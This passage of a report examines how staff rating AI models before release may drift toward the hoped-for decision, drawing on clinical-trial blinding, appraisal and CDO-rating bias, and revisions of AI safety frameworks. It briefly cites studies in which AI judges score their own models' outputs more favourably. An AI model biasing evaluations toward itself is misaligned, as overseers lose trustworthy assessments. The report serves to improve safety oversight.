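Only hiding the planned decision removes drift directly, but the other three pieces of information can reveal it. A new version number suggests that a launch is near, and favourable earlier ratings suggest what everyone is hoping for.

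A coordinator can keep the date from people who judge safeguards and still tell them about the users and filters.

The model's identity is harder to hide. Staff who have worked with a model for weeks will probably recognise it from a transcript. Their experience may also be the best evidence available, as Anthropic believed with Claude Opus 4.6. A rater who has only read an anonymous file can't report that the model loses track of priorities over a week. Hiding the identity therefore suits evidence that a rater can judge from a file alone.

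A company can hide the threshold from raters by asking them what a model can do and having someone else compare the answers with the policy. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 instead named the safety level at stake in its title. A blinded version could have asked for the percentage chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, without mentioning a safety level. Staff who know the company's published policy might still guess the question's purpose.

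### Patients with two assessors

In many clinical trials, an assessor judges whether each patient has improved. An assessor who knows which patients got the new drug may see improvement where a blinded assessor would not. In 2012, Hróbjartsson and colleagues published a review of trials in which both kinds of assessor had judged the same outcome in the same patients. This comparison closely matches the definition of drift, because the evidence stays the same and only what the rater knows changes.

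Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, give the result as a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose that blinded assessors find 50% of patients still ill on a placebo and 40% still ill on the drug. The odds of still being ill are 50/50 = 1 on the placebo and 40/60 = 0.67 on the drug, so the odds ratio is 0.67. A lower number means a better drug. Then

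ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that, for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of blinded assessors. In the example, unblinded assessors would therefore get an odds ratio of 0.64 × 0.67, or about 0.43. If they agreed that half the placebo patients were still ill, they would have to judge 30% of the drug patients to be ill, because 0.43 / 1.43 = 0.30. The drug's benefit would appear to be 20 percentage points instead of 10.

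But when Page and colleagues pooled four other studies, they got a ratio of 1.01, almost no difference. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues later reviewed 47 studies of blinding in *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) and got results in between. The first two rows below come from the 2016 review and the other three from the 2023 one. The last column applies each ratio to the same imaginary drug.

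| Comparison of unblinded and blinded assessors | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Apparent benefit, if blinded assessors find 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients, subjective outcomes | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) | 20 points |
| Different trials, mixed outcomes, four studies | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) | 10 points |
| Same patients, three studies | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) | 14 points |
| Different trials, twelve studies | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) | 15 points |
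| Different trials, adjusted for other differences, one study | 1.04 (0.88–1.22) | 9 points |

Part of the conflict between 0.64 and 1.01 comes from what the assessors were judging. The four pooled studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, which leave much less room for opinion. The studies also compared different trials, and trials with blinded assessors may differ from those without them in many other ways. Pitre and colleagues mention that researchers may take the most care to blind assessors when bias is a serious danger, in which case the unblinded trials would mostly be those where bias was least likely to matter.

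Poor reporting also makes it harder to compare trials with blinded and unblinded outcome assessors. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, looked at 125 trials in leading medical journals in which at least some of the people involved knew who was getting which treatment. About half of the published reports did not make clear whether the outcome assessors knew. A reviewer who has to guess will put some trials in the wrong group, which makes the two groups look more alike.

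The 2020 MetaBLIND study, a large comparison across trials, found no evidence that blinding changed results. According to Pitre and colleagues, its estimates were too imprecise to rule out either exaggerated or understated benefits. They found similar results when they considered only subjective outcomes, so the mixture of outcomes probably isn't the full explanation. They also write that comparisons within trials showed larger effects than comparisons across trials, but for yes-or-no outcomes their figures are 0.86 within trials and 0.82 across them.

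The comparisons within trials deserve the most weight, because the blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. They suggest a real bias, though the ratio may be closer to 0.86 than to 0.64. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations when they scored patients on a scale. When the outcome was the time until an event, the equivalent ratio was 0.73.

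The bias may have run the other way in one unusual group of trials, which compared oral and intravenous versions of the same drug for an eye infection. Unblinded assessors rated the new oral version worse than blinded assessors did, with a ratio of 1.33, but the 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.82 means this could be chance. If the effect is real, the unblinded assessors may have trusted the intravenous version more. A safety rater who distrusts a launch could likewise become stricter after hearing about it.

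Blinding is also much easier when the assessor has no other job in the trial. Kahan and colleagues found that assessors were blind in 71% of trials with independent assessors, compared with 24% of trials that relied on the patients' own doctors or carers. They suggest sending photographs or recordings to an outside committee. A developer could similarly send test transcripts to staff on a team that has no part in the launch.

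### House appraisals and the agreed price

American banks usually have a house appraised before lending money to buy it. The appraiser normally knows the price the buyer and seller have agreed on, and a lower valuation can disrupt the sale. A safety rater who knows the release date is in a similar position, because both are meant to check an outcome that other people have already settled on.

More than 90% of home appraisals come in at or above the contract price, according to Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. This could happen without bias if most buyers agreed to pay a fair price. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, compares two appraisals of the same home made within six months of each other, one of them by an appraiser who did not know the contract price. Appraisers who knew the price gave valuations that were 4.2% to 8.3% higher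 on average, and they were more than twice as likely to value the home at or above the contract price.

*Your Lender's Appraisal is Likely 4% Too High*, a Real Estate Decoded blog post about the research, gives the number of homes as 8,533. It reports that 45% of the appraisals reached the contract price when the appraiser didn't know that price, and 93% reached it when the appraiser knew it.

An appraiser works out a value from recent sales of similar homes, which leaves several places for judgement. The informed appraisers described the homes differently, chose different sales for comparison and adjusted the prices differently. In *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* (2019), the same team traced most of the bias to the weight that appraisers gave each sale. Suppose three similar homes, after adjustments, point to values of $280,000, $290,000 and $310,000.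 With equal weights the house is worth about $293,000. With weights of 20%, 20% and 60% it is worth

0.2 × 280,000 + 0.2 × 290,000 + 0.6 × 310,000 = $300,000

If the valuation happens to match the contract price, the sale can go ahead, and every figure in the appraisal is accurate. The researchers found that unequal weighting raised an additional 23% of valuations to or above the contract price.

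Staff who rate an AI model also have to weigh conflicting evidence, such as alarming test scores and reassuring opinions from colleagues. A rater could drift without misreading any result, just by giving the reassuring evidence more weight, and someone checking the report for errors wouldn't find any.

The comparison is imperfect because, according to the blog post, the informed appraisal came second, so rising prices or repairs could account for part of the difference. The contract price is also evidence of a home's value, because somebody has agreed to pay it. An appraiser who considers it may be more accurate. But the bank already knows the price and wants a separate opinion, just as executives need one from a safety team.

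Appraisers may also have had a financial reason to reach the price. The 2019 study found more bias on homes associated with loan officers and brokers the appraiser often worked with. The gap between informed and uninformed appraisals may therefore reflect both honest misreading and a wish to please. Blinding works against both, because an appraiser who doesn't know the price can't aim for it.

### Releasing the context in stages

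Sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008, is a compromise between telling a forensic analyst everything and telling them nothing. A sample from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people, and an analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may be too quick to find it in the mixture. The analyst therefore interprets the sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Any later change goes on the record next to the original interpretation.

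A developer could do this with a safety rating:

1. A coordinator gives the rater an evidence file with no model name, release plan or earlier ratings.
2. The rater records a rating with reasons, and the coordinator stores a dated copy.
3. The coordinator tells the rater about the model's users and safeguards, and the rater can revise the rating with a written reason.
4. The rater sees the earlier ratings, and last of all the release plan, with the same right to revise.

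The rater eventually gets all the context that full blinding would have withheld, and the company gets a record of when the rating changed. The filters may justify an improvement after step 3, but an improvement after the rater learned only the launch date would be hard to justify.

The same record helps against the influence of a superior's opinion, which Wilks found among auditors, because the rater writes down the first rating before hearing that opinion. But people may defend what they have already written, so a rater could keep a poor first rating after hearing something that should change it. The coordinator, who knows the plan, also chooses what goes in the file, and a poor selection could favour release even if the rater is fully blinded.

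*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes an automated version. Before learning which model wrote an answer, a judge sends a coded fingerprint of its score to a shared public ledger. The judge later reveals the score, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint. This would stop a judge from changing its score after learning the model's name, but it would not prove that the judge was blind when it scored the answer, because it might have learned the name some other way. A company that only wants a dated record could email its first ratings to an outside organisation.

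### Hiding the model's name

AI researchers have mostly studied what raters believe about the model itself. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people to use one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. A web page introduced the model either accurately or as a stronger or weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model on an image, a job application and some humorous acronyms.

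Before using the model, people who had read an overstated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read an understated one rated it at 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. The gap on a scale of usefulness and ease of use was smaller, at 0.43 standard deviations. Both gaps narrowed after people used the model but did not close. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work.

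One reason for caution about these numbers is that the researchers tested the gap for statistical significance only before use. Another is that their description of the procedure puts the first survey before the web page, although the rest of the paper says the web page came first. If the survey did come first, the web page can't have caused the gap before use. However, people given flattering descriptions were using weaker models on average, so any gap in their favour that remained at the end is more striking than it looks.

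The participants rated usefulness and intelligence. A flattering description may have the opposite effect on a safety rating, because a rater who hears that a model is the company's most powerful yet may expect it to be more dangerous. Hiding the model's name could then make the rating less severe.

Author labels can also affect automated judges' choices. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models each write a blog post on each of ten topics, then pick the best post on each topic. Claude picked its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with correct labels, and 18.5% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Part of that last drop may have occurred because the same test labeled ChatGPT's posts as Claude's, making them stronger competition.

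Scores for particular qualities, such as coherence, moved by at most 12 percentage points, while the choice of a favourite moved by up to 50. This suggests that names influence raters less when the questions are specific. But the experiment used only 30 short posts, and the paper reports no significance tests.

Hiding which model wrote an answer may leave much of a judge's bias in place. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Visa's research group asked five models to explain which kinds of business carry the most payment risk, then to score their own and each other's explanations out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points above the other judges' average when names were visible, and 0.56 points above it when they were hidden. GPT-5.1 scored its own work below the other judges' average, by 0.33 points with names and 0.30 without. On average,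 hiding the names reduced the judges' biases by about a quarter and reversed none of them.

The researchers think each judge has its own scoring habits. A judge might also recognise its own writing by its style, even without a label. 26 payment experts scored the same explanations without knowing which model had written them. The automated judges scored 0.46 points higher than the experts when they could see the model names and 0.43 points higher when they couldn't, so the names had little to do with their leniency. One weakness is that the instructions appear to have asked each judge to make ten scoring passes and average them itself, which may not be the same as ten separate runs.

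The experiment behind Pardasani and Singh's ledger proposal is weaker evidence. They compared named and anonymous answers for 36 combinations of judge, model and type of question. Three differences were significant at the 5% level in their summary results, and chance alone would produce about two. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because a positive gap in their formula means the anonymous answer scored higher, but they describe it in the text as a gain from revealing the name.

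Removing names from text that a judge scores takes little effort, and the evidence is good enough to justify it. But a rater may know that the company is launching something in June without knowing which model produced a transcript, or may know the model's name without knowing whether the company will ever release it. The experiments on names therefore don't show how much drift a company would remove by hiding the release plan. Gupta and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving automated judges notes about deployment, but those notes didn't mention a planned release either.

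### A test that a developer could run

A company could test whether knowing about a planned release affects its raters by giving them all the same evidence files and telling a random half about the plan. Their instructions would otherwise be identical.

The number of raters needed depends on the size of the drift. If d is the drift divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings, then

raters in each group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

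The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a drift of that size. For a drift of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63 people per group, which a small correction raises to 64. On the invented safety scale, where the standard deviation is 5 points, 128 people in total would be enough to detect a drift of 2.5 points.

Few companies have 128 people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and Anthropic's surveys had fewer than 20 respondents each. A small team can get more information from each person by having everyone rate many files. Suppose eight raters each read 40 short files from past and current tests. For each rater, a random half of the files come with a note giving a planned release date, and the rest come with an irrelevant note of similar length. Four raters see each file with the date and four see it without.

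Each rater then acts as their own control, so it doesn't matter that some people are stricter than others. If ratings of the same file still scatter by 5 points, the variance of one rater's difference between the two sets of 20 files is 5² × (1/20 + 1/20) = 2.5. Raters may also differ in how much they drift. If that varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, it adds 2² = 4 to the variance. The standard error of the average drift across eight raters is

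√((2.5 + 4) / 8) ≈ 0.9 points

With so few raters, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a drift of about 3 points. At half an hour per file, the rating would take each person 20 hours. The dates should be real, so that the company doesn't have to deceive its staff. The files should include plenty of ambiguous results, because raters are unlikely to drift on a model that obviously passes or fails.

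Raters who see a date on some files and not on others may work out what the test is for and correct themselves. A company with enough raters can avoid this by giving each one only files with a date or only files without. Raters who see no date may also assume that a release is coming, as employees of an AI company reasonably might. If half of them assume this, and drift as much as the raters who were given a date, the measured difference will be half the real drift. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many raters, or about 250 in each group instead of 64. The company should therefore ask all raters at the end whether they thought a release was planned.

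If even eight raters are too many, a company can ask two qualified people outside the launch team to rate the file before they hear the launch plan, and record their ratings beside the official one. Two ratings are too few to measure average drift, because they could differ from the official one by several points by chance. But if both people independently rate the file well below the official rating, someone should find out why before the launch.

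## Whether criteria fixed in advance hold

Even a rater who doesn't know about the launch needs a standard to judge by. If that standard is loose, people who do know the plan can interpret it to favor the launch. Criteria fixed in advance should make this harder. They worked well in a small psychology experiment, but the companies that rate bonds and AI models write their own criteria and can ignore or rewrite them.

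### Redefining merit

Predecisional distortion changes how good a fact looks. People can also change how much weight they give each fact. A model might do alarmingly well on a coding test but badly on week-long projects. Someone who wants to release it can say that long projects matter more. If the results had been reversed, the same person could have said that the coding test mattered more. Either position is reasonable, so a colleague who hears only one can't tell whether the wish to release the model came before the argument.

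Experimenters can detect whether people shift their criteria to suit a candidate by varying which candidate has which strengths. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess an applicant for police chief who was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise or well educated. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had, even though they saw the same strengths in a man and a woman with the same file. When the job was professor of women's studies, the bias favoured women.

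In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004), participants compared a man and a woman for a job at a construction company. One candidate had more education and the other had more experience. Participants who preferred the man tended to justify their choice by citing whichever he had more of.

Uhlmann and Cohen also tested a remedy by having some participants commit to the importance of each qualification before they learned the applicant's gender. In this group, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the freedom to redefine the job helped cause the bias and didn't just excuse it.

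The result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment with a hypothetical choice, so it is weaker evidence than the medical trials on blinding. The participants also committed to their criteria before they had anyone to prefer, whereas an AI company already hopes to release models when it writes its safety framework. Unlike the participants, the company can also change its criteria later.

### Discretion beside a formal model

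Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had far more exact criteria than AI developers have now, and they still used discretion in applying them. The products they rated included collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche loses money first and the AAA tranche last. A bigger AAA tranche lets the bank sell more of the pool as very safe.

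Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs using data from a leading agency. For each pool, the agency's model estimated a loss so severe that the pool would almost never exceed it. Whatever remained after such a loss could carry an AAA rating:

AAA share the model allows = 100% − severe loss rate

adjustment = actual AAA share − AAA share the model allows

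If a pool would almost never lose more than 30%, the model allows 70% AAA. An agency that grants 80% has made an adjustment of 10 percentage points. Griffin and Tang (2009) give these averages in a draft of the paper:

| CDOs, by the AAA share the model allowed | Model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| All 916 | 63.4% | +12.1 points | 75.5% |
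| Highest fifth | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

The agencies granted more AAA than their model allowed in 84% of cases, and they added more when the model allowed less. The model's result explained about half of the variation in the adjustment. The agencies had always said that a committee sets the rating and considers factors outside the model, such as the manager's experience or insurance on the pool. Those two factors and backup sources of cash added less than one percentage point to the share of the variation that Griffin and Tang could explain.

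Part of this pattern would appear even if the committee was sensibly correcting a model that was sometimes too harsh, because the lowest results would then get the largest additions. But sensible corrections should not have made the ratings less accurate, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, even after Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of CDO and the year of issue.

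Like safety raters before a launch, the credit-rating analysts knew what result everyone wanted. The prospectus for a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) typically made certain minimum ratings a condition of the sale, and banks could run the rating agency's software themselves before asking for a rating.

The agency had published the highest chance of default it would accept for an AAA rating, but it did not keep to this fixed cut-off either. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, the next category down. When the adjustments are also counted, the average AAA tranche had only the protection required for BBB, two categories below AA.

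According to the draft, the agency had published the stricter cut-off since at least 2002, but new CDOs began to meet it only around April 2007. The agency kept reviewing older CDOs under the looser standard, and Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. Outsiders needed the agency's own data to notice that a precise, public criterion had gone unmet for years.

A companion paper, Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), comes closer to measuring drift. It compares two departments of the same agency, one that rated new CDOs and one that monitored them afterwards. The department rating new CDOs made more favourable assumptions. Tempkin (2011), in *Raters ignored internal feedback during CDO frenzy*, reports that the comparison covered 355 CDOs, each with a monitoring report within 180 days of its rating. The monitoring department's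 estimates proved more accurate, but the agency downgraded none of the CDOs at the time of that first report.

The two departments therefore judged similar evidence, but a sale depended on only one department's judgment. The evidence was not identical, because a pool was often incomplete when the agency first rated it, but Griffin and Tang found that changes in the pools did not explain the gap between the departments. The departments also had different financial incentives, so the gap could come from those incentives, from knowing the hoped-for rating, or from both.

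No agency seems to have answered the 2012 study directly. S&P declined to comment to Tempkin on the companion paper. Moody's told him that the method described in the paper did not appear to be its own, and that it used the same method for new and existing ratings. Tempkin had managed communications for S&P's structured finance group until the end of 2009.

Standard & Poor's (2013) gave a general defence of its 2007 CDO ratings when the US government threatened to sue over them. It argued that its analysts had acted in good faith, that almost everyone had failed to predict the full extent of the housing downturn, and that other agencies had independently given the same CDOs the same ratings.

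The analysts may well have acted in good faith, since people can drift from a standard without meaning to. The housing downturn helps explain why so many CDOs failed, but not why the agency had been missing its own cut-off for years beforehand. The agreement between agencies is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of S&P and Moody's, found that agencies adjusted ratings above what their models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

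The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires credit-rating agencies to record why a final rating differs materially from the one a model implies. AI developers could do the same whenever staff override a test's cut-off, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6's 427-fold speed-up. Companies may still fail to keep such records, however. The SEC's enforcement staff have claimed that S&P broke this rule.

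### How AI developers revise their frameworks

AI developers' criteria are mostly written commitments, so a company can loosen them by changing the text. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result.

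Of the 306 material changes to the frameworks' existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. Zhu classed changes that went in both directions as weakenings, and without those cases the figure is 70%. The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. With these included, weakenings make up 48% of 479 changes. These counts don't show whether the additions or the weakenings mattered more for safety.

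Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research is one of the looser ones. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. The later version gives no number and refers only to "historical rates", although DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Zhu also checked whether people could learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Eight of the twelve pairs had one. The remaining four were all from xAI, which published no account. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, including additions:

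| What the account tells a reader | Changes | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed and in which direction | 140 | Identified | Identified |
| The commitment or its general type, but not the direction or substance | 134 | Silent | Identified |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | Silent | Silent |
| Share of changes that are silent | | 64% | 30% |

A changelog entry that reads only "procedural commitments changed" would count as silent under the strict standard but not under the lenient one. The strict rate is more useful for checking whether a particular promise still holds, while the lenient rate measures how often readers had no hint of where to look.

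Developers were also less open about weakenings: under the strict standard, 70% were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight pairs. If both kinds of change were equally likely to be silent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but could be chance. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, because the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on what they have added.

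These figures depend on many small judgements, and Zhu was the only person who made them independently of a language model. Claude models did the first round of coding, repeated it and served as second coders. Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disagreements. The second coders' agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

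The disagreement had little effect on the totals. In a sample of 50 commitments, the second coders' strict rates were 52% and 55%, and Zhu's was 58%. The checks affected the lenient rate more. During them, Zhu reclassified 84 changes from silent to partly announced, which lowers the lenient rate but can't affect the strict rate, because the strict rate counts both groups. Models from the same family may share blind spots, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between people would be.

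Zhu does not compare revisions with the dates of model releases, so the figures don't show whether companies loosened their frameworks shortly before a launch. The only comparison over time is between revisions made before and after 1 January 2026, when a California law began requiring large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60% before that date and 67% after it, but there were too few revisions to judge the law's effect.

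### A security standard narrowed before a launch

In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in ASL-3, the stricter protections it applied to the model. These included protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

The old standard covered theft by employees, but the new one made an exception for employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that theft was not a large part of the danger from amateurs trying to make weapons, and that the danger from AI automating research did not depend on theft.

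Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after the launch. Anthropic had not said how many employees had this access, and he thought a large share of the technical staff might have it. Criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account, so he doubted that Anthropic could keep them out if it couldn't defend against its own staff. He also pointed out that someone might steal the model for an unrelated reason, and it could then spread to people who wanted weapons.

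The timing also worried Greenblatt. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, the company had little obvious reason to change the standard. If it didn't, the company may have been breaking its own policy until the change took effect. Greenblatt allowed for innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. Or a late security check, which the policy may not have required, might have found a weakness that the company covered with temporary measures until it changed the standard. Anthropic had not published enough for him to tell.

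Greenblatt did not think the weaker security made Opus 4 itself very dangerous. He credited Anthropic with publishing the change in marked-up form, and thought most other developers had worse policies. Zhu's measure counts no change in a marked-up revision as silent. Anthropic marks up most of its revisions, but not its largest, the 2026 rewrite between its ratings of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That rewrite made 86 material changes, and Anthropic gave no hint of 27 of them in its account of the rewrite.

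One person replied to Greenblatt that even an unbiased company would sometimes lower its standard at a late stage. On this view, a company that can't understand a risk far in advance will understand it better nearer the time, and may reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt accepted that a reasonable company might do this, but he thought it should have to explain itself. He saw much of the value of a published policy in outsiders being able to criticise it in advance, and a last-minute change leaves them no time to do so.

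Narrowing the standard was a change of criterion, not drift in the rating. As with Astra's Critical rating, any pressure from the launch may have affected the safeguards rather than the capability rating.

### Changing a rule for the next model

Developers have good reasons to revise their criteria. Even a precise cut-off is useless if every new model passes the test, which is why Anthropic relied on a staff survey for Opus 4.6. Some rules also turn out to be mistaken, and a framework that could never change would keep them. It would also have excluded the 173 commitments that Zhu counted as new.

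But a company can change a rule for future models without changing it for the one under review. Imagine a model that must meet five requirements and has an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing depends on when the company drops a requirement:

| What the company does | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Keeps all five requirements | 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% |
| Drops one before seeing any results | 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% |
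| Waits, then drops one if the model failed only that one | 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 74% |

The company never drops more than one requirement. Waiting helps the launch much more because the company can see which requirement is blocking it.

A developer could therefore rate each model under the framework version in force before the model's first test results, and apply any looser version only to later models. It could still tighten a rule immediately. If it thought an old rule was wrong for the current model, it could publish its findings under both versions and explain why it preferred the new one. For Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to state whether its security met the old standard, which is what Greenblatt wanted to know.

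Fixing criteria in advance is difficult when models come out quickly. Anthropic released several between May and September 2026, so the next model may already be in testing when the company revises a rule, and staff may know which requirements it will struggle to meet. A loosened rule should therefore first apply to a model that has no results yet, which may not be the next one released.

Ratings made under different versions of the criteria are also not comparable. After April 2007, an AAA rating from the same agency meant something different for new CDOs than for older ones, but investors saw the same label. A developer can avoid this confusion by stating the framework version beside each rating.

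Keeping the same version of the criteria offers little protection if the wording is vague. A reviewer who found that a model had doubled the pace of research would have struggled to call that increase insubstantial under DeepMind's earlier threshold, but could do so under the later wording without breaking or changing any rule.

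## Whether pre-registered scoring helps

Even with a precise threshold, staff can wait until they have seen the questionnaire answers to decide which ones count. Suppose a company's threshold is whether a model could double the pace of research. Its framework probably doesn't say how many people will judge this, whether a half-finished questionnaire counts, or what happens if the judges disagree. Someone who wants the launch to go ahead can settle each of these questions in favour of launching without changing the threshold.

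In pre-registered scoring, a company writes down how it will score the results before it has any, and files a dated copy of the plan where it can't make changes. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from medicine, psychology and economics. At least one large study of AI models has used it, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes the ratings developers use to decide on releases.

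### What a plan settles

| Part of the plan | Example of a rule | What staff could otherwise do after seeing the results |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 16 people drawn at random from a list of regular users | Ask more people until the result improves |
| Exclusions | Unreadable answers count as unsafe | Drop inconvenient answers as errors |
| Scoring rule | One named judge with fixed instructions | Switch to a more lenient judge |
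| Follow-up | Everyone answers again or nobody does | Question only the alarming answers |
| Combination | The model has to pass every test separately | Average one bad result with three good ones |
| Conclusion | Four alarming answers mean the threshold is not ruled out | Decide that four isn't many |

These choices can matter as much as a misreading of the evidence. Suppose there are four reasonable ways to combine a model's test results into a safety score out of 100, and their scores scatter around the merited score with a standard deviation of 3 points. Staff who calculate all four and report the highest will overstate the score by an average of

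1.03 × 3 ≈ 3.1 points

The 1.03 is the average of the largest of four independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The overstatement is smaller if the four methods tend to agree. If staff pick the highest score because a launch is coming, ratings drift toward the expected release decision, even if staff read every transcript correctly and could defend the method they chose.

### Registration in other fields

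ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where researchers register medical trials and state their main outcome in advance, opened in 2000. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

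A researcher who has named one main outcome can't replace it with whichever outcome happened to improve, so registration should reduce the number of successes. But a comparison of two periods can't show that registration caused the fall. By 2000 many heart patients were already taking effective drugs, so a new drug had less room to help. Researchers may also have found the easiest treatments first. A convincing test would need unregistered trials from the same years, but most large trials began registering at about the same time.

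Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, avoided the problem of different periods by comparing registered reports with ordinary papers in psychology. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish whatever the result. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

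Part of that gap probably comes from the promise to publish, because ordinary journals tend to reject papers whose hypotheses failed. Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier experiments, perhaps because someone doubted them. So we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from fixing the plan in advance. For a developer, the nearest equivalent would be to have an outsider approve the test plan and to promise to publish the result even if it delays the launch.

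Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examine registration and analysis plans separately in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking means trying different analyses until a result is statistically significant, and it leaves a suspicious number of results just past the cut-off. Registered trials showed about as much of this as unregistered ones, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less.

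Economists who write complete plans may be more careful in general, so this does not prove causation either. But it suggests that a developer would gain little by registering only that it will survey staff about a model, without the details in the table above, which limit its choices later.

Researchers also depart from their plans, so a plan is only useful if someone compares it with what they did. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two had no deviations from their plans, and only one of the other 25 disclosed all of its deviations, even though the researchers had volunteered for scrutiny.

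### Hiding the result until the method is settled

It is hard to write a complete plan for a test nobody has run before. Physicists often use blind analysis instead, working with real data but hiding the final result from themselves until they have settled the method.

In the 1930s the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. His answer depended on an angle in the apparatus, so he asked a machinist to make it roughly 340 degrees and did not measure it exactly until he had finished the rest of the work. Physicists now often have a computer do something similar:

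displayed result = real result + secret number

The team sees only a result that a computer has altered with a secret number while it looks for faulty instruments, decides which data to exclude and estimates the errors. The computer then removes the secret number, and the team publishes the result, whatever it is. Without this precaution, people tend to look hard for mistakes when a result surprises them and stop looking when it matches their expectations. A safety team that expects a pass could likewise stop checking once it sees one.

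A developer could use the method when staff have to clean up data. If some survey respondents turn out to have barely used the model, for example, someone could hide everyone's answers until the team has recorded its decision about how much experience a respondent needs. This works for numbers that staff can separate from the rest of the data, but not for a transcript in which a model plainly helps someone build a weapon, because anybody who reads the transcript has seen the result.

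### A registered study of AI models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used registration, blinding and a fixed standard together. It tested whether models give equally safe answers when they are controlled by a scaffold, which is software that calls a model several times and passes text between the calls. The study covered six models, three scaffolds and four sets of test questions, on social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

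Gringras registered in advance that a measured effect would count as no practical difference only if its whole 90% interval lay between −2 and +2 percentage points. Two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, and both intervals fell within this margin, even though both declines were statistically significant. Without a registered margin, a company could have called the same 0.8 points "a significant decline in safety" or "a negligible change", whichever it preferred. The third scaffold lowered the share by 7.3 points, well outside the margin.

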